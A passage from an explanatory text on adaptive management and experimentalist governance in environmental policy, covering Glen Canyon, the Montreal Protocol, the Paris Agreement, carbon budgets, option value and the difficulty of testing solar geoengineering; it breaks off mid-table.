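Westgate and colleagues searched academic journals and found 1,336 articles on adaptive management in ecology and related fields. Only 61 claimed to describe it in practice, covering 54 projects. Articles gave quantitative results for 27 of these projects. Only 13 projects compared their results with a model, and ten of those tried at least two different actions. By this count, between a fifth and a quarter of the projects that claimed to practise adaptive management ran something like a real test.

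The true share may be higher or lower. The search left out books and most government reports, which probably describe some good projects. Another 58 articles described projects that were just starting, and some may have produced results later. But a project that never got beyond a planning meeting is unlikely to appear in a journal.

Later research on controlling invasive animals found a similar gap. Most projects that claimed to practise adaptive management did set goals, act and count the animals, but they did not use models to forecast what would happen. They therefore had no stated prediction to check against the counts.

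The term is also now used for policies that are merely flexible. In July 2026 the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Reclamation Publishes Final Environmental Impact Statement for Future Colorado River Operations* (2026) announced an "adaptive decision framework" for Lake Powell and Lake Mead through 2036. Flexibility is useful in a drought, but it does not by itself test a hypothesis.

The longest-running of Westgate and colleagues' 13 projects manages the hunting of ducks and other waterfowl in the United States. It benefits from having scientists compare the predictions of several rival models of the bird populations with monitoring results. It also helps that counts and hunting rules can both change every year, so managers get many chances to learn and a mistake lasts only a season.

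### Why tests fail or never start

In a 2007 review of more than 100 attempts at adaptive management in fisheries, Walters traced most failures to a lack of money for monitoring, decision-makers unwilling to admit uncertainty, and a shortage of people prepared to lead such a difficult project.

Monitoring has to continue for as long as the effects take to appear, which may outlast a budget or a manager's time in the job. Money can also run short just when the evidence is most needed. Power sales from dams on the Colorado have helped pay for the Glen Canyon research, so the drought that is changing the river is also reducing the money for studying it.

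Short-term losses are a problem because they fall on particular people. If managers close the lake, fishers lose income this year, while the benefit of better rules is uncertain and arrives later. A control group can be equally unpopular, because its members go without something they believe would help them. The National Academies' *Decision Support and Learning*, part of a 2009 report on climate decisions, points out that nobody wants to document a failure, so officials tend to design tests with too little statistical power. At the lake, managers might cut the catch by 5 per cent instead of closing the fishery. The fishers would hardly object, but the change in the stock would probably be too small to distinguish from normal yearly variation.

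Managers who accept losses may also stop a promising test too early. Melis and colleagues suggest waiting for two or three results from each option before abandoning it. With the lake's probabilities, giving up after one failure would wrongly drop a working policy 40 per cent of the time, while giving up only after two failures would do so 16 per cent of the time.

Some disputes concern values, so more data cannot settle them. The advisory group for Glen Canyon has 25 seats, for federal agencies, Native American tribes, the seven states that share the river, environmental groups, river guides, trout anglers and buyers of the dam's electricity (Bureau of Reclamation's *Glen Canyon Dam Adaptive Management Work Group Meeting* (2026)). Anglers want plenty of trout near the dam, while conservationists worry about the trout that swim downstream. The Pueblo of Zuni objected to killing trout near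 the mouth of the Little Colorado, a place its members hold sacred, and a better estimate of how many chub this saved would not resolve that objection.

Warm water in the river has led to a similar dispute. It speeds up the chub's growth, but it also suits smallmouth bass, which eat chub. In 2024 and 2025, operators released cold water from deep in Lake Powell to stop the bass from spawning, and the evidence suggested that this worked. But the deep outlets have no turbines, so the power system had to buy replacement electricity, which cost $19 million in 2024 and $6.5 million in 2025. In August 2026 the Bureau of Reclamation decided not to release cold water that year because of the strain on power generation (Newsday, 2026). More monitoring could show how many bass a cold release prevents, but not how much people should pay to protect the chub.

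### Which climate decisions suit it

The National Academies concluded that explicit experiments are rarely practical in climate policy, because goals differ, results arrive late, and adaptive management assumes one decision-maker whose goals stay the same during the test. They preferred deliberation with analysis, in which the people affected set goals together, work with experts on the evidence, and then reconsider both the goals and the choices. This handles disputes like those at Glen Canyon better, but it does not by itself separate a policy's effect from the effects of other changes.

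Their conclusion applies less to small, local measures for adapting to a warmer climate. They cite research suggesting that adaptive management works best on a small scale, when it can produce clear results in the time available, when the plan includes stopping rules, and when the institutions involved can change course. A city choosing road surfaces could meet all four conditions. Pale surfaces may cool a street, or they may reflect heat onto pedestrians. The city could lay them in some streets, measure pedestrians' heat exposure over the next summer, and resurface those streets if the results were bad.

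For larger policies, the National Academies saw more promise in the passive form. Governments are already responding to climate change in different ways and under different conditions, so researchers could compare their results. In 2009, however, the network needed to collect and interpret those results did not exist.

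## Experimentalist governance and international climate policy

In experimentalist governance, a centre sets broad goals and local units may choose the means only if they report their results. Both the goals and the means change after regular comparison of those results. The reporting requirement makes this one way to build the network for comparing policies that the National Academies found missing. The legal scholar Charles Sabel and the political scientist Jonathan Zeitlin developed the idea in studies of the European Union from 2008. Sabel later applied it to climate change with the political scientist David Victor.

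### The cycle

Sabel and Zeitlin described four steps:

1. The centre and the local units agree on a provisional goal and a way to measure progress, after consulting the people affected.
2. The local units, which may be regions, agencies or firms, pursue the goal in their own way.
3. In return, they report their results, and peers who tried other means question them.
4. Everyone revises the means and, if necessary, the goal, and the cycle starts again.

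Suppose a country wants to halve the gas its homes burn within ten years. One region subsidises heat pumps and another trains installers. After two years, gas use has fallen by 3 per cent in the first region and 9 per cent in the second. Officials from the first region visit the second and find that its newer houses explain part of the gap, but also that households there wait two weeks for an installer, compared with six months in the first region. The first region starts training installers. The visitors also notice that some households have replaced gas boilers with oil ones, so the government changes the goal from cutting gas use to cutting emissions from heating.

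Many governments set targets and leave regions to meet them, but few revise the targets based on what the regions learn. Ralston (2012), in *Dewey and Hayek on Democratic Experimentalism*, traces the idea of doing so to a 1998 article by Sabel and Michael Dorf. They took the view that goals are provisional from Dewey, and benchmarking from Japanese manufacturers. In benchmarking, a company looks for rival products that are better than its own but within its power to copy. They also liked Brandeis's picture of states as laboratories, but his states, like the centres in Ostrom's polycentric systems, did not have to share their results.

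Peer comparison cannot isolate a cause as a controlled trial can, so the visiting officials could only guess how much of the gap was due to newer houses. It is better at showing what is possible. For example, one old stone cottage kept warm by a heat pump disproves a region's claim that this cannot be done.

Sabel and Victor (2016), in *Making the Paris Process More Effective*, recommend experimentalist governance for problems that people agree are urgent but that nobody knows how to solve in detail. The method also needs people with practical knowledge of the problem, such as engineers, farmers or local officials. They recommend direct bargaining instead when governments know what they want and how to get it, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they negotiated limits on nuclear weapons.

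### The penalty default

A firm that profits from the present arrangement has little reason to help replace it. It can join the search for alternatives and keep reporting that none works. Ralston thinks Dorf and Sabel underestimated this kind of strategic behaviour. Sabel's later work relies on a penalty default to deal with it.

A penalty default is a harsh rule that applies when people fail to cooperate, so that cooperation becomes the better choice. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner introduced the term in contract law in 1989. For example, American courts will generally not enforce a contract for the sale of goods that leaves out the quantity, which in effect sets the quantity at zero. Neither the buyer nor the seller wants that, so they write down the quantity and the court doesn't have to guess it.

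Sabel and Victor describe a version in which the penalty is usually exclusion from a valuable market, after a firm or government has persistently withheld information or refused to use it. Suppose a firm makes foam with a harmful chemical, and finding a substitute would cost £20 million. If the authorities banned the foam before the firm had a substitute, it would lose a market worth £200 million. The firm should start searching if it thinks the chance of a ban is above 10 per cent.

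At first the chance of a ban may be only 5 per cent, because it would leave builders without insulation. If a rival then finds a substitute, the authorities can ban the old foam with little harm to anyone else, and the chance rises to, say, 60 per cent. The firm's expected loss from doing nothing rises from £10 million to £120 million. One innovator can therefore make the threat of a ban believable to all the other firms.

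The EU's carbon charge on imports contains a small penalty default. An importer without a verified figure for the emissions from making a tonne of steel pays according to a default figure plus an EU mark-up. A steelmaker with a clean plant therefore has a reason to disclose its emissions data.

### How the Montreal Protocol worked

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were once common in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and cleaning solvents. In the 1970s scientists discovered that they thin the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed industrial countries to halving their use of the main CFCs by 1998. Sabel and Victor make the treaty their main example in a 2020 Boston Review essay, which they expanded into the book *Fixing the Climate* (2022). They stress that the treaty's founders knew little, and that governments had not agreed on how great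 the danger was, whether substitutes would arrive in time, or whether 50 per cent was the right cut.

Under the treaty, separate committees covered refrigerants, foams, solvents, fire extinguishers and crop fumigants. Their members came from industry, universities and government regulators, so a firm that denied that a substitute existed might serve on the same committee as one that sold it. Each committee reviewed pilot projects and judged whether a substitute was reliable and cheap enough for general use.

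The governments then used these reviews to change the schedule. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010, and a fund paid for by rich countries covered essentially all their costs.

Some uses proved harder. People with asthma relied on inhalers that used CFCs to propel the medicine, and an untested replacement could have harmed them. The governments therefore allowed "essential use" exemptions, which countries had to apply for. The committee consulted doctors, drug companies and device makers country by country about substitutes and timing. The amounts in the Ozone Secretariat's *Summary by year of essential use exemptions* show how the exemptions shrank:

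| Year | CFCs exempted (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| 1996 | 13,870 |
| 2000 | 8,367 |
| 2004 | 7,720 |
| 2006 | 2,039 |
| 2009 | 682 |
| 2010 | 2,488 |
| 2012 | 908 |

The exemptions were generous at first. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1998)603* (1998) put manufacturers' worldwide use of CFCs at about 10,000 tonnes a year, for some 500 million inhalers, while governments exempted more than 13,500 tonnes in 1997. Progress stalled between 2001 and 2004. In 2003 the governments set the default at zero, as with the contract that omits a quantity. From late 2005 an industrial country would get no exemption unless it had filed a plan for phasing out CFC inhalers that contained only salbutamol, the most common asthma drug.

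Exemptions fell by 57 per cent between 2004 and 2005. The new rule may have contributed, but substitutes had also been on the market for several years, and there was no country outside the rule to serve as a comparison. The jump in 2010 came from developing countries, where a ban began that year and inhaler makers now needed exemptions. *Succes for the Replacement of CFCs by HFCs in Pharmaceutical Aerosols*, an industry article, reports that use had fallen to about 300 tonnes by 2013 and that the industry expected 2015 to be the last year of exemptions.

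The new inhalers, like many new refrigerators and air conditioners, used hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the governments met in Kigali, Rwanda, and amended the treaty to cover HFCs. Industrial countries have to cut their use by 85 per cent by 2036 and most developing countries by 80 per cent by 2045. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), almost all countries have met their initial targets, and world production and use peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. HFC use in inhalers is again among the harder uses to cut.

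This extension is the clearest example of the cycle's last step because the governments changed the goal after the solution to one problem created another. They created the treaty to protect the ozone layer and now also use it to limit warming.

### Checking reports against the air

The Montreal Protocol has a check on reported figures that most policies lack. CFCs have hardly any natural sources, so scientists can estimate global emissions by measuring the gases in the air. In 2018 they found that emissions of one type, CFC-11, had been rising for about five years, though governments reported almost no production. Scientists then used further measurements to trace roughly half of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again soon after the findings became public and the Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers.

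A similar gap remains for HFC-23, a by-product of making other chemicals and one of the most potent greenhouse gases. The Ozone Secretariat reports that the governments, at their November 2026 meeting, asked for more scientific analysis and encouraged countries to share their measurements voluntarily. They could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations in regions that have few.

At the same meeting they agreed on $695 million for the developing countries' fund for 2027 to 2029. By the Secretariat's count, the treaty has phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. This is strong evidence that the chemicals have gone, but weaker evidence that the committees and schedules were the reason. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that the cuts countries had made by 1989 were roughly what they would have made out of self-interest without a treaty. That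 argument is less plausible for the later bans, which covered the difficult uses and the poorer countries.

### California's cars and Europe's rivers

Sabel and Victor's other examples are the California Air Resources Board, which regulates vehicle emissions, and the EU's Water Framework Directive.

In 1990 the California board required 2 per cent of the cars that large manufacturers sold there in 1998 to produce no exhaust emissions, rising to 10 per cent in 2003. Batteries improved too slowly, so in 1996 the board dropped the requirement for the years before 2003, and it later loosened the 2003 requirement too. It tightened the rules again once the technology had improved. By 2024 about a quarter of new cars in the state were electric or plug-in hybrids, compared with about a tenth nationally. California's wealth and climate probably explain part of the difference, and federal subsidies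 helped everywhere.

The board's rules on ordinary exhaust have a longer record. Between 1960 and 2010, the concentration of organic vapours that help form smog fell about fiftyfold in Los Angeles air, though fuel sales roughly tripled. Makers of catalytic converters and other pollution-control devices gained from strict rules, so industry was not united in opposing the board.

The board's power depends on a federal waiver, because US law otherwise bars states from setting their own vehicle standards. In June 2025 Congress revoked the waiver for California's plan to make all new cars zero-emission or plug-in hybrid by 2035. Carmakers that had delayed then had less to fear than those that had invested.

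The Water Framework Directive of 2000 is designed to follow the cycle closely. EU countries share the goal of "good" water, each river basin has its own plan, and governments report and revise the plans every six years. Sabel and Victor see tangible progress on pollution from farms, but the overall results are poor. The European Environment Agency found that only 37 per cent of surface waters were in good ecological condition in 2021, about the same as six years earlier, though the directive originally required all of them to reach it by 2015.

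The grading hides some improvements, because a river's worst result decides its grade. A river that passes on fish, plants and insects but fails on phosphorus fails overall. But the directive does have a weakness that the ozone treaty avoided, which is that a government that wants more time to clean up a river grants itself the extension and explains its reasons in its plan. Under the ozone treaty, an industrial country that wanted CFCs for inhalers had to persuade the other governments and a committee of experts.

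### The Paris Agreement compared with the model

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country submits a pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, followed by a stronger one every five years. Countries report every two years on their emissions and their progress. Every five years they also review their collective progress in a global stocktake, which they are supposed to take into account in their next pledges.

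| Step | Montreal Protocol | Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Broad goal | End the use of listed chemicals | Keep warming well below 2°C and try for 1.5°C |
| Local discretion | Firms and regulators choose the substitutes | Countries choose their policies and their own targets |
| Reporting | Countries report production and use, and scientists can check the air | Countries report emissions and progress every two years |
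| Peer comparison | Committees compare solutions within a sector | Experts check each report, but the stocktake judges only the world as a whole |
| Revision | Governments tighten or relax schedules that bind everyone | Each country revises its own pledge |
| Penalty default | Trade restrictions and loss of markets | None |

In Sabel and Zeitlin's model, local units choose the means to a goal they share. Under the Paris Agreement, each country also chooses how much to contribute to the goal, which affects what it learns from its results. Suppose existing policies will cut a country's emissions by 20 per cent. It can report a success if it pledges 15 per cent, but must report a failure if it pledges 30 per cent and manages 25, even though it cut emissions by more. The climate scientist Joeri Rogelj (2026) noted that countries on track for their pledges had typically set targets much weaker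 than their current trends implied.

Peer comparison under the Paris Agreement is also weak. The agreement requires reviewers to be "non-intrusive" and "non-punitive", and the global stocktake assesses only countries' collective progress. Over the past decade, emissions fell in 63 countries and rose in 124. Experimentalist reviewers would examine what the 63 had done and whether others could copy it. Sabel and Victor proposed in 2016 that the United States, China and the EU volunteer their own policies for such a review, outside the UN process. They also wanted countries' pledges to include risky policies that might fail.

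Their more basic complaint is that the Paris Agreement organizes information by country, when most solutions are specific to a sector. A Swedish and a German steelmaker trying different ways to replace coal can learn more from each other than two national climate ministries can. Solutions for power grids and buildings depend more on local conditions, but people who work on them can still learn from failures elsewhere.

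The Paris Agreement does not penalize countries that pledge little, report late or leave. By the end of September 2025, more than seven months after the original deadline, only 60 of 193 parties had submitted or announced targets for 2035, according to Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable*. The United States left the agreement in January 2026.

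Sabel and Victor still think the Paris Agreement is useful because it justifies penalties that others have to impose. Almost every government accepted its goals, so campaigners can invoke them against companies that are slow to act, and governments can cite them when they restrict trade.

### Pledges and targets in 2026

Countries' pledges fall far short of the goals they agreed to. The UN Environment Programme's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) found that it was no longer possible to keep warming from exceeding 1.5°C. In the best remaining scenario, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100.

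| | Change in world emissions, 2025 to 2035 |
|---|---|
| New pledges, if countries meet them in full | 11 to 15 per cent lower |
| Needed to keep warming below 2°C | 24 per cent lower |
| Needed for the best remaining path to 1.5°C | 45 per cent lower |

The shortfall in 2035 is 6 billion tonnes a year for the 2°C path and 16 billion for the 1.5°C path, compared with world emissions of 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports that warming would reach 2.6°C in 2100 if countries met their latest pledges and 2.8°C under current policies.

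A year earlier, the projection with pledges was 2.3 to 2.5°C (PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025*, 2025). These projections measure progress imperfectly because they also change when researchers revise their methods. These revisions accounted for 0.1°C of the improvement between the 2024 and 2025 reports.

The UN's annual climate conference met in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026 and, for the first time since 2009, ended without an overall agreement. Countries disagreed about whether the text should mention a transition away from fossil fuels. European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) says that oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia, together with Russia, blocked this wording, and that more than 130 parties refused a text without it. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), written for the Third World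 Network, an advocacy group, blames the EU. It reports that many developing countries would have accepted the text, and it disputes the figure of 130.

Both accounts describe a process in which a minority can block a decision, because the climate convention works by consensus. If each of 195 countries independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a proposal, all of them would accept it only about 14 per cent of the time. Countries act in blocs, which improves the odds, but one determined bloc can still veto a proposal. The ozone treaty lets a two-thirds majority, including majorities of both rich and poor countries, adjust its schedules if consensus fails. In practice governments have settled these matters without a vote, but a country that holds out knows the others could outvote it.

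Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* reports that COP31 agreed on 36 items. But the conference put off a work programme on cutting emissions and guidance on what national pledges should contain, which might have made the pledges easier to compare.

Outside the negotiations, about 80 countries signed a pledge that electricity should supply 35 per cent of the world's final energy use by 2035 (Carbon Brief's *COP31*, 2026). A smaller group with a measurable goal is close to what Sabel and Victor recommend. However, the pledge does not define "clean" electricity, so a country could contribute to the goal by burning more coal in power stations. Signatories would notice this only if they compared emissions as well as electricity use.

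### Who does the experimenting

The political theorist Alyssa Battistoni, replying to Sabel and Victor in Boston Review, accepted their criticism of the Paris Agreement but thought climate change was mainly a struggle for power, whereas they had treated it as a problem of institutional design. Fossil-fuel companies have funded climate science denial and lobbied against agreements, and she saw no reason to expect them to search for solutions in good faith.

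She also objected that firms and regulators do the experimenting while citizens play only a marginal part. Sabel and Victor quote Dewey's remark that the wearer knows where the shoe pinches and the shoemaker knows how to fix it. In her view, their shoemakers are multinational companies, and people whose shoes pinch have been complaining for years. The inhaler case supports her, since the committee consulted doctors, drug companies and device makers about what patients needed, and patients hardly appear in Sabel and Victor's account.

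Battistoni wanted more experiments, but of a different kind. Her examples include free bus routes in Lawrence, Massachusetts, and a European scheme that starts energy-saving renovation with low-income housing. She would judge a trial partly by whether it creates supporters who will defend the next one. Most households gained from Canada's consumer carbon charge, but few defended it, which shows why such support matters. But supporters can also keep a failed policy alive, as the heat-pump installers did in the earlier example. A popular free bus route that takes no cars off the road would pass that test without helping the climate.

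Sabel and Victor partly answer the point about power. They do not expect good faith, and a penalty default works on firms that would prefer to do nothing. They say protesters help create this default by making delay costly. They also expect industries to split. DuPont, the best-known maker of CFCs, broke with other producers and called for a phase-out, partly because the chemicals were a small part of its business and endangered its reputation.

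An oil company cannot easily do the same, because oil is most of its business. But a carmaker can sell electric cars, and a power company can build wind farms. The approach is therefore more promising for industries that burn fossil fuels than for those that extract them.

Experimentalist governance leaves open who would penalize those that don't cooperate. In the ozone case, the United States and other rich countries threatened laggards with trade sanctions. A powerful country can also use threats to prevent cooperation. Sabel and Victor praised the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, as a forum where Maersk and governments tested cleaner ships together. In October 2025 its members were due to adopt a rule that would have charged ships for exceeding emissions limits. The United States threatened supporters with tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions, and the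 members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year.

### Whether ozone resembles energy

Many critics think the ozone treaty succeeded because the problem it addressed was easy. A few companies made CFCs, for a limited set of products. Battistoni compares the value of CFC production in 1987, $2.2 billion, with the oil and gas industry's revenue in 2019, $2.5 trillion, which is about 500 times as much after adjusting for inflation. She adds that the substitutes were more profitable for the main producers, a point Sabel and Victor mention only in brackets.

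The Ozone Secretariat partly agrees. Its 2026 note explains that limiting production and use suited HFCs because substitutes existed for many of their uses, and that the climate treaties, which control emissions, were less suitable.

Sabel and Victor concede that replacing fossil fuels is a far larger disruption, but reply that the ozone problem looks easy only in retrospect. In 1987 nobody knew how quickly industry could switch, what it would cost, or how much compensation developing countries would need, and the committees and the fund worked these things out as they went. Sabel and Victor also propose splitting the problem into sectors. Relatively few companies make aircraft or large ships, so a committee on either would resemble the refrigerants committee more than a conference of 195 governments does.

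Sabel and Victor's 2022 book adds cases with many producers, including Irish dairy farms and Brazilian forests, which help show that the method can work outside a concentrated industry. But they chose cases where they saw success, so the cases cannot show how often the method works. Estimating that would require listing the regimes that followed the cycle, including those that failed, and comparing them with regimes that did not follow it. The Water Framework Directive would count against the method on most measures.

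Energy has become more comparable to ozone in one respect. Solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts at the time of the Paris Agreement, so electricity now has substitutes for fossil fuels that were not available when the first climate treaty was written. Steel, cement and aviation are still at the stage where a committee would be reviewing pilot plants. Inhalers show how long that stage can last. They accounted for only about 1 per cent of the CFCs the world had been using, few companies made them, and rich countries paid for the change in poorer ones, yet replacing them still took almost twenty years after the 1996 ban.

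## Problems too slow or too dangerous for trial and error

Trial and error works when results arrive soon enough to act on and mistakes are small enough to survive. The slow replacement of CFCs in inhalers did little damage because inhalers used so few of them. Fossil fuels cause most global warming, so spending twenty years testing ways to replace them would do far more harm. With climate change, results often arrive too late to act on, and mistakes with some proposed remedies may be too large to survive.

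### Conditions for a policy experiment

Bobrow and Dryzek (1987), in *Policy analysis by design*, compared five schools of policy analysis, using air pollution in an imaginary Smoke Valley as their example. They considered experiments suitable only for problems that were well structured, fairly static and easy to break into parts, and for which people agreed on the criteria for success. According to Huitema and colleagues, Bobrow and Dryzek suspected that hardly any problem met all four conditions.

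A problem is well structured when people know what they want, what they could do and roughly where each option would lead. Climate change partly meets this condition. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) uses a median estimate of 0.45°C of warming for every trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted. Researchers know much less about how households and companies will respond to a given policy.

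The problem also changes over time. Suppose a home burns 10,000 kilowatt-hours of gas a year, which emits about 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and a heat pump could keep it just as warm with 3,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. The heat pump would cause 3 tonnes of emissions if all the electricity came from coal, at about 1 kilogram per kilowatt-hour, but 0.3 tonnes if most of it came from wind and solar power, at 0.1 kilograms. A trial could correctly find that heat pumps raise emissions, and the finding could be wrong ten years later if the grid had moved from coal to wind and solar.

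The example also shows that climate change is hard to break into parts, because the effect of a heat-pump subsidy on emissions depends on what the government does about power stations. An evaluator can partly get round this by measuring how much gas and electricity people use and recalculating the emissions as the power supply changes.

Climate change clearly fails the condition of agreed criteria, because governments that want emissions to fall still disagree about who should pay. Huitema and colleagues also cite research on social experiments that adds three conditions: a single decision-maker with clear goals, a short list of well-known options, and enough time to wait for the results. Climate change fails the first and third of these, because nearly 200 governments make climate policy and time is short.

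These conditions are ideals, and a problem that fails one of them may still allow a useful trial. The American cities that tested reworded letters came close to meeting every condition, so suitable problems are probably less rare than Bobrow and Dryzek thought. A city could, for example, test which letter persuades more households to insulate their lofts.

### Six policies in turn or all at once

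Suppose the world had six promising climate policies, and a fair trial of each took five years. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) puts 2026 carbon dioxide emissions, including those from deforestation, at 43.3 billion tonnes. If emissions stayed at that level during the trials, the order of testing would matter a great deal.

| | One after another | All at once |
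|---|---|---|
| Time to test six policies | 30 years | 5 years |
| Emissions in that time | 1,299 billion tonnes | 217 billion tonnes |
| Warming from those emissions | about 0.6°C | about 0.1°C |

The remaining carbon budget is the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit while keeping warming below a chosen limit. For 1.5°C it is now 150 billion tonnes, or about three and a half years of emissions, so even the parallel trials would end too late. For 2°C, the Global Carbon Project put the budget at 1,055 billion tonnes in January 2026, which leaves about 1,010 billion after this year's emissions. Emissions during the parallel trials would use about a fifth of that. Emissions during the sequence would use all of it in a little over 23 years, during the trial of the fifth policy.

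These figures assume that no trial cuts emissions and that the sequence runs to the end. If instead exactly one of the six policies works, and the world stops testing once it finds that policy, testing them one at a time would take 17.5 years on average, 12.5 years longer than testing in parallel. The extra emissions, about 540 billion tonnes, would warm the planet by about a quarter of a degree.

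Parallel trials give less precise results because each covers fewer places. A government that tests policies one at a time can also use what it learned from one to design the next.

Nobody can schedule trials to finish just before the carbon budget runs out, because the budget is uncertain. Forster and colleagues estimated it at 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026 for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, but say it could be about 200 billion higher or lower depending on how far countries cut other pollutants. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) reports that the estimate was also 130 billion a year earlier. The world emitted about 42 billion tonnes in between, but scientists' estimate of human-caused warming rose less than expected, which largely offset those emissions. For an 83 per cent chance, the budget at the start of 2026 was 30 billion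 tonnes, which the world has already used.

Governments can cut emissions while they run trials by adopting any policy that already passes the adoption threshold, meaning its expected gain exceeds its expected loss, and testing the doubtful ones. The world has been slow to do this. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) finds that climate action has essentially stalled for five years, as long as one trial in the example, and that current policies would lead to 2.7°C of warming by 2100.

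### Which results arrive early

Some effects of a climate policy appear within months, and others may take longer than the careers of everyone who worked on it.

| Result | When it appears | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Weeks or months | Installers charge more while they are still learning |
| Compliance | Months | Companies misreport |
| Emissions | One or two years | Weather, fuel prices, later revisions |
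| Warming | Decades | Natural variation |
| Ice loss and sea level | Decades to centuries | Ice responds slowly to past warming |
| Tipping points | Perhaps only after the world has crossed them | A good record up to that point |

Even emissions are a rough guide from year to year. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) projects a 0.4 per cent fall in emissions from fossil fuels and cement, with a range from a 1.5 per cent fall to a 0.6 per cent rise. Researchers also raised their estimates for past years by about 0.3 billion tonnes a year, twice the projected fall, partly because they now think cement reabsorbs less carbon dioxide. A revision that affects every year in the same way changes the level more than the trend, so it has less effect on comparisons over time.

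The fall may also have little to do with climate policy. Oil emissions dropped by 1.9 per cent, largely because the conflict in Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz. Glen Peters of the Global Carbon Project cautions that a one-year drop is not a peak unless structural change causes it.

Global warming responds slowly to changes in policy. Forster and colleagues estimate that human activity is warming the planet by 0.27°C a decade. Suppose new policies halved that rate while natural variation still moved the global temperature by about 0.1°C from year to year. A trend fitted to ten years of temperatures would have a standard error of about 0.11°C a decade, almost as large as the change scientists were looking for. After twenty years the error would be about 0.04°C a decade, and they could be fairly confident that warming had slowed.

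A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system keeps changing by itself. Past a certain temperature, for example, an ice sheet might go on shrinking even if warming stopped. Suppose scientists know only that a threshold lies between 1°C and 3°C of warming, with every point in that range equally likely. The chance of crossing it between 1°C and 1.5°C is 25 per cent. If the world reaches 1.5°C without crossing it, the chance of crossing it in the next half-degree is 33 per cent. If the world reaches 2°C without crossing it, that chance rises to 50 per cent.

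In this example, a run of good results is a reason for more caution, although with most policies it would be a reason for more confidence. Scientists might also need decades to notice that the ice sheet had passed its threshold, so the results might seem good after it had done so. Calculating a policy's effect on the climate from the emissions it prevents also works much better for gradual warming than for thresholds whose position is unknown.

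### The value of keeping options open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that an action people cannot undo has a hidden cost, because it prevents them from using information that arrives later. Economists call the benefit of being able to use that information "option value".

Suppose a government could spend £10 billion on a pipeline network to heat homes with hydrogen. In ten years it will know whether hydrogen has become cheap. The network will be worth £18 billion if it has and £4 billion if it hasn't, and the two are equally likely. The average is £11 billion, so building now brings an expected gain of £1 billion. If the government waits, it can choose to build only if hydrogen has become cheap. Waiting therefore gives it a 50% chance of gaining £8 billion, which is an expected gain of £4 billion. It should wait unless ten years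 without the network would cost more than £3 billion.

The same reasoning can favour acting early. Suppose further emissions would push an ice sheet past its threshold, causing either £16 trillion or £2 trillion of damage with equal probability. The world can prevent this by cutting emissions for two decades, at a cost of £5 trillion a decade. After the first decade, scientists will know how bad the damage would be.

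| Plan | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Make no cuts and cross the threshold | ½ × 16 + ½ × 2 = £9 trillion |
| Commit to cuts for both decades | 5 + 5 = £10 trillion |
| Cut for one decade, then decide | 5 + ½ × 5 + ½ × 2 = £8.5 trillion |

If the world considered only a permanent commitment, it would reject emissions cuts as too expensive. But cutting for a decade and then deciding is the cheapest plan, because the world can stop cutting if the damage turns out to be mild, while crossing the threshold now could not be undone if the damage turned out to be severe.

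Climate policy often involves both kinds of irreversibility, because cutting emissions usually means building things that last. Both are reasons to delay a new coal power station, which ties up money for decades and emits carbon dioxide for as long as it runs. The two considerations conflict in the case of the hydrogen network. Solar panels reduce the conflict because a country can add them a few at a time and stop if something better appears.

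The economist Charles Kolstad argued in the 1990s that the irreversibility of emissions should affect today's decision only if people might later want to bring emissions below zero. Otherwise they could make up for emitting too much by cutting faster. Little of the 1.5°C carbon budget is left, so people may well want to remove carbon dioxide from the air, but they have little ability to do it. According to the Global Carbon Project, new removal technologies, as opposed to planting trees, offset less than 30 minutes' worth of a year's fossil emissions. Forster and colleagues add that removal could probably reverse a small excess of emissions, but that some models suggest it would work less well for a large one.

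The National Research Council's *Informing an Effective Response to Climate Change* (2010) recommends iterative risk management, which suits problems that are too slow or too dangerous for trial and error. A government chooses steps that reduce risk based on what it knows now, then revises them as it learns more.

### Whether anyone can test solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. In the most studied version, stratospheric aerosol injection, aircraft would release a gas such as sulphur dioxide about 20 kilometres up, where it would form tiny reflective particles. Volcanoes sometimes do this naturally, and the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the world by about half a degree for a year or two.

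In *A Test for Geoengineering?* (2010), Robock, Bunzl and colleagues argued that nobody could test stratospheric geoengineering in the atmosphere without carrying it out in full. One reason is that a continuing programme would add gas to air that already contained particles, and those particles would grow. Larger particles reflect less sunlight per tonne and fall out of the sky sooner. A small release into clean air can show how particles form, but not how much gas a long programme would need.

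Natural variation is the other difficulty. Suppose researchers alternate years of injection with the same number of years without it, and the global temperature varies by 0.1°C from year to year. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the cooling, they would need roughly this long:

| Cooling during the test | Years with injection | Years without |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5°C | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2°C | 4 | 4 |
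| 0.1°C | 16 | 16 |
| 0.05°C | 63 | 63 |

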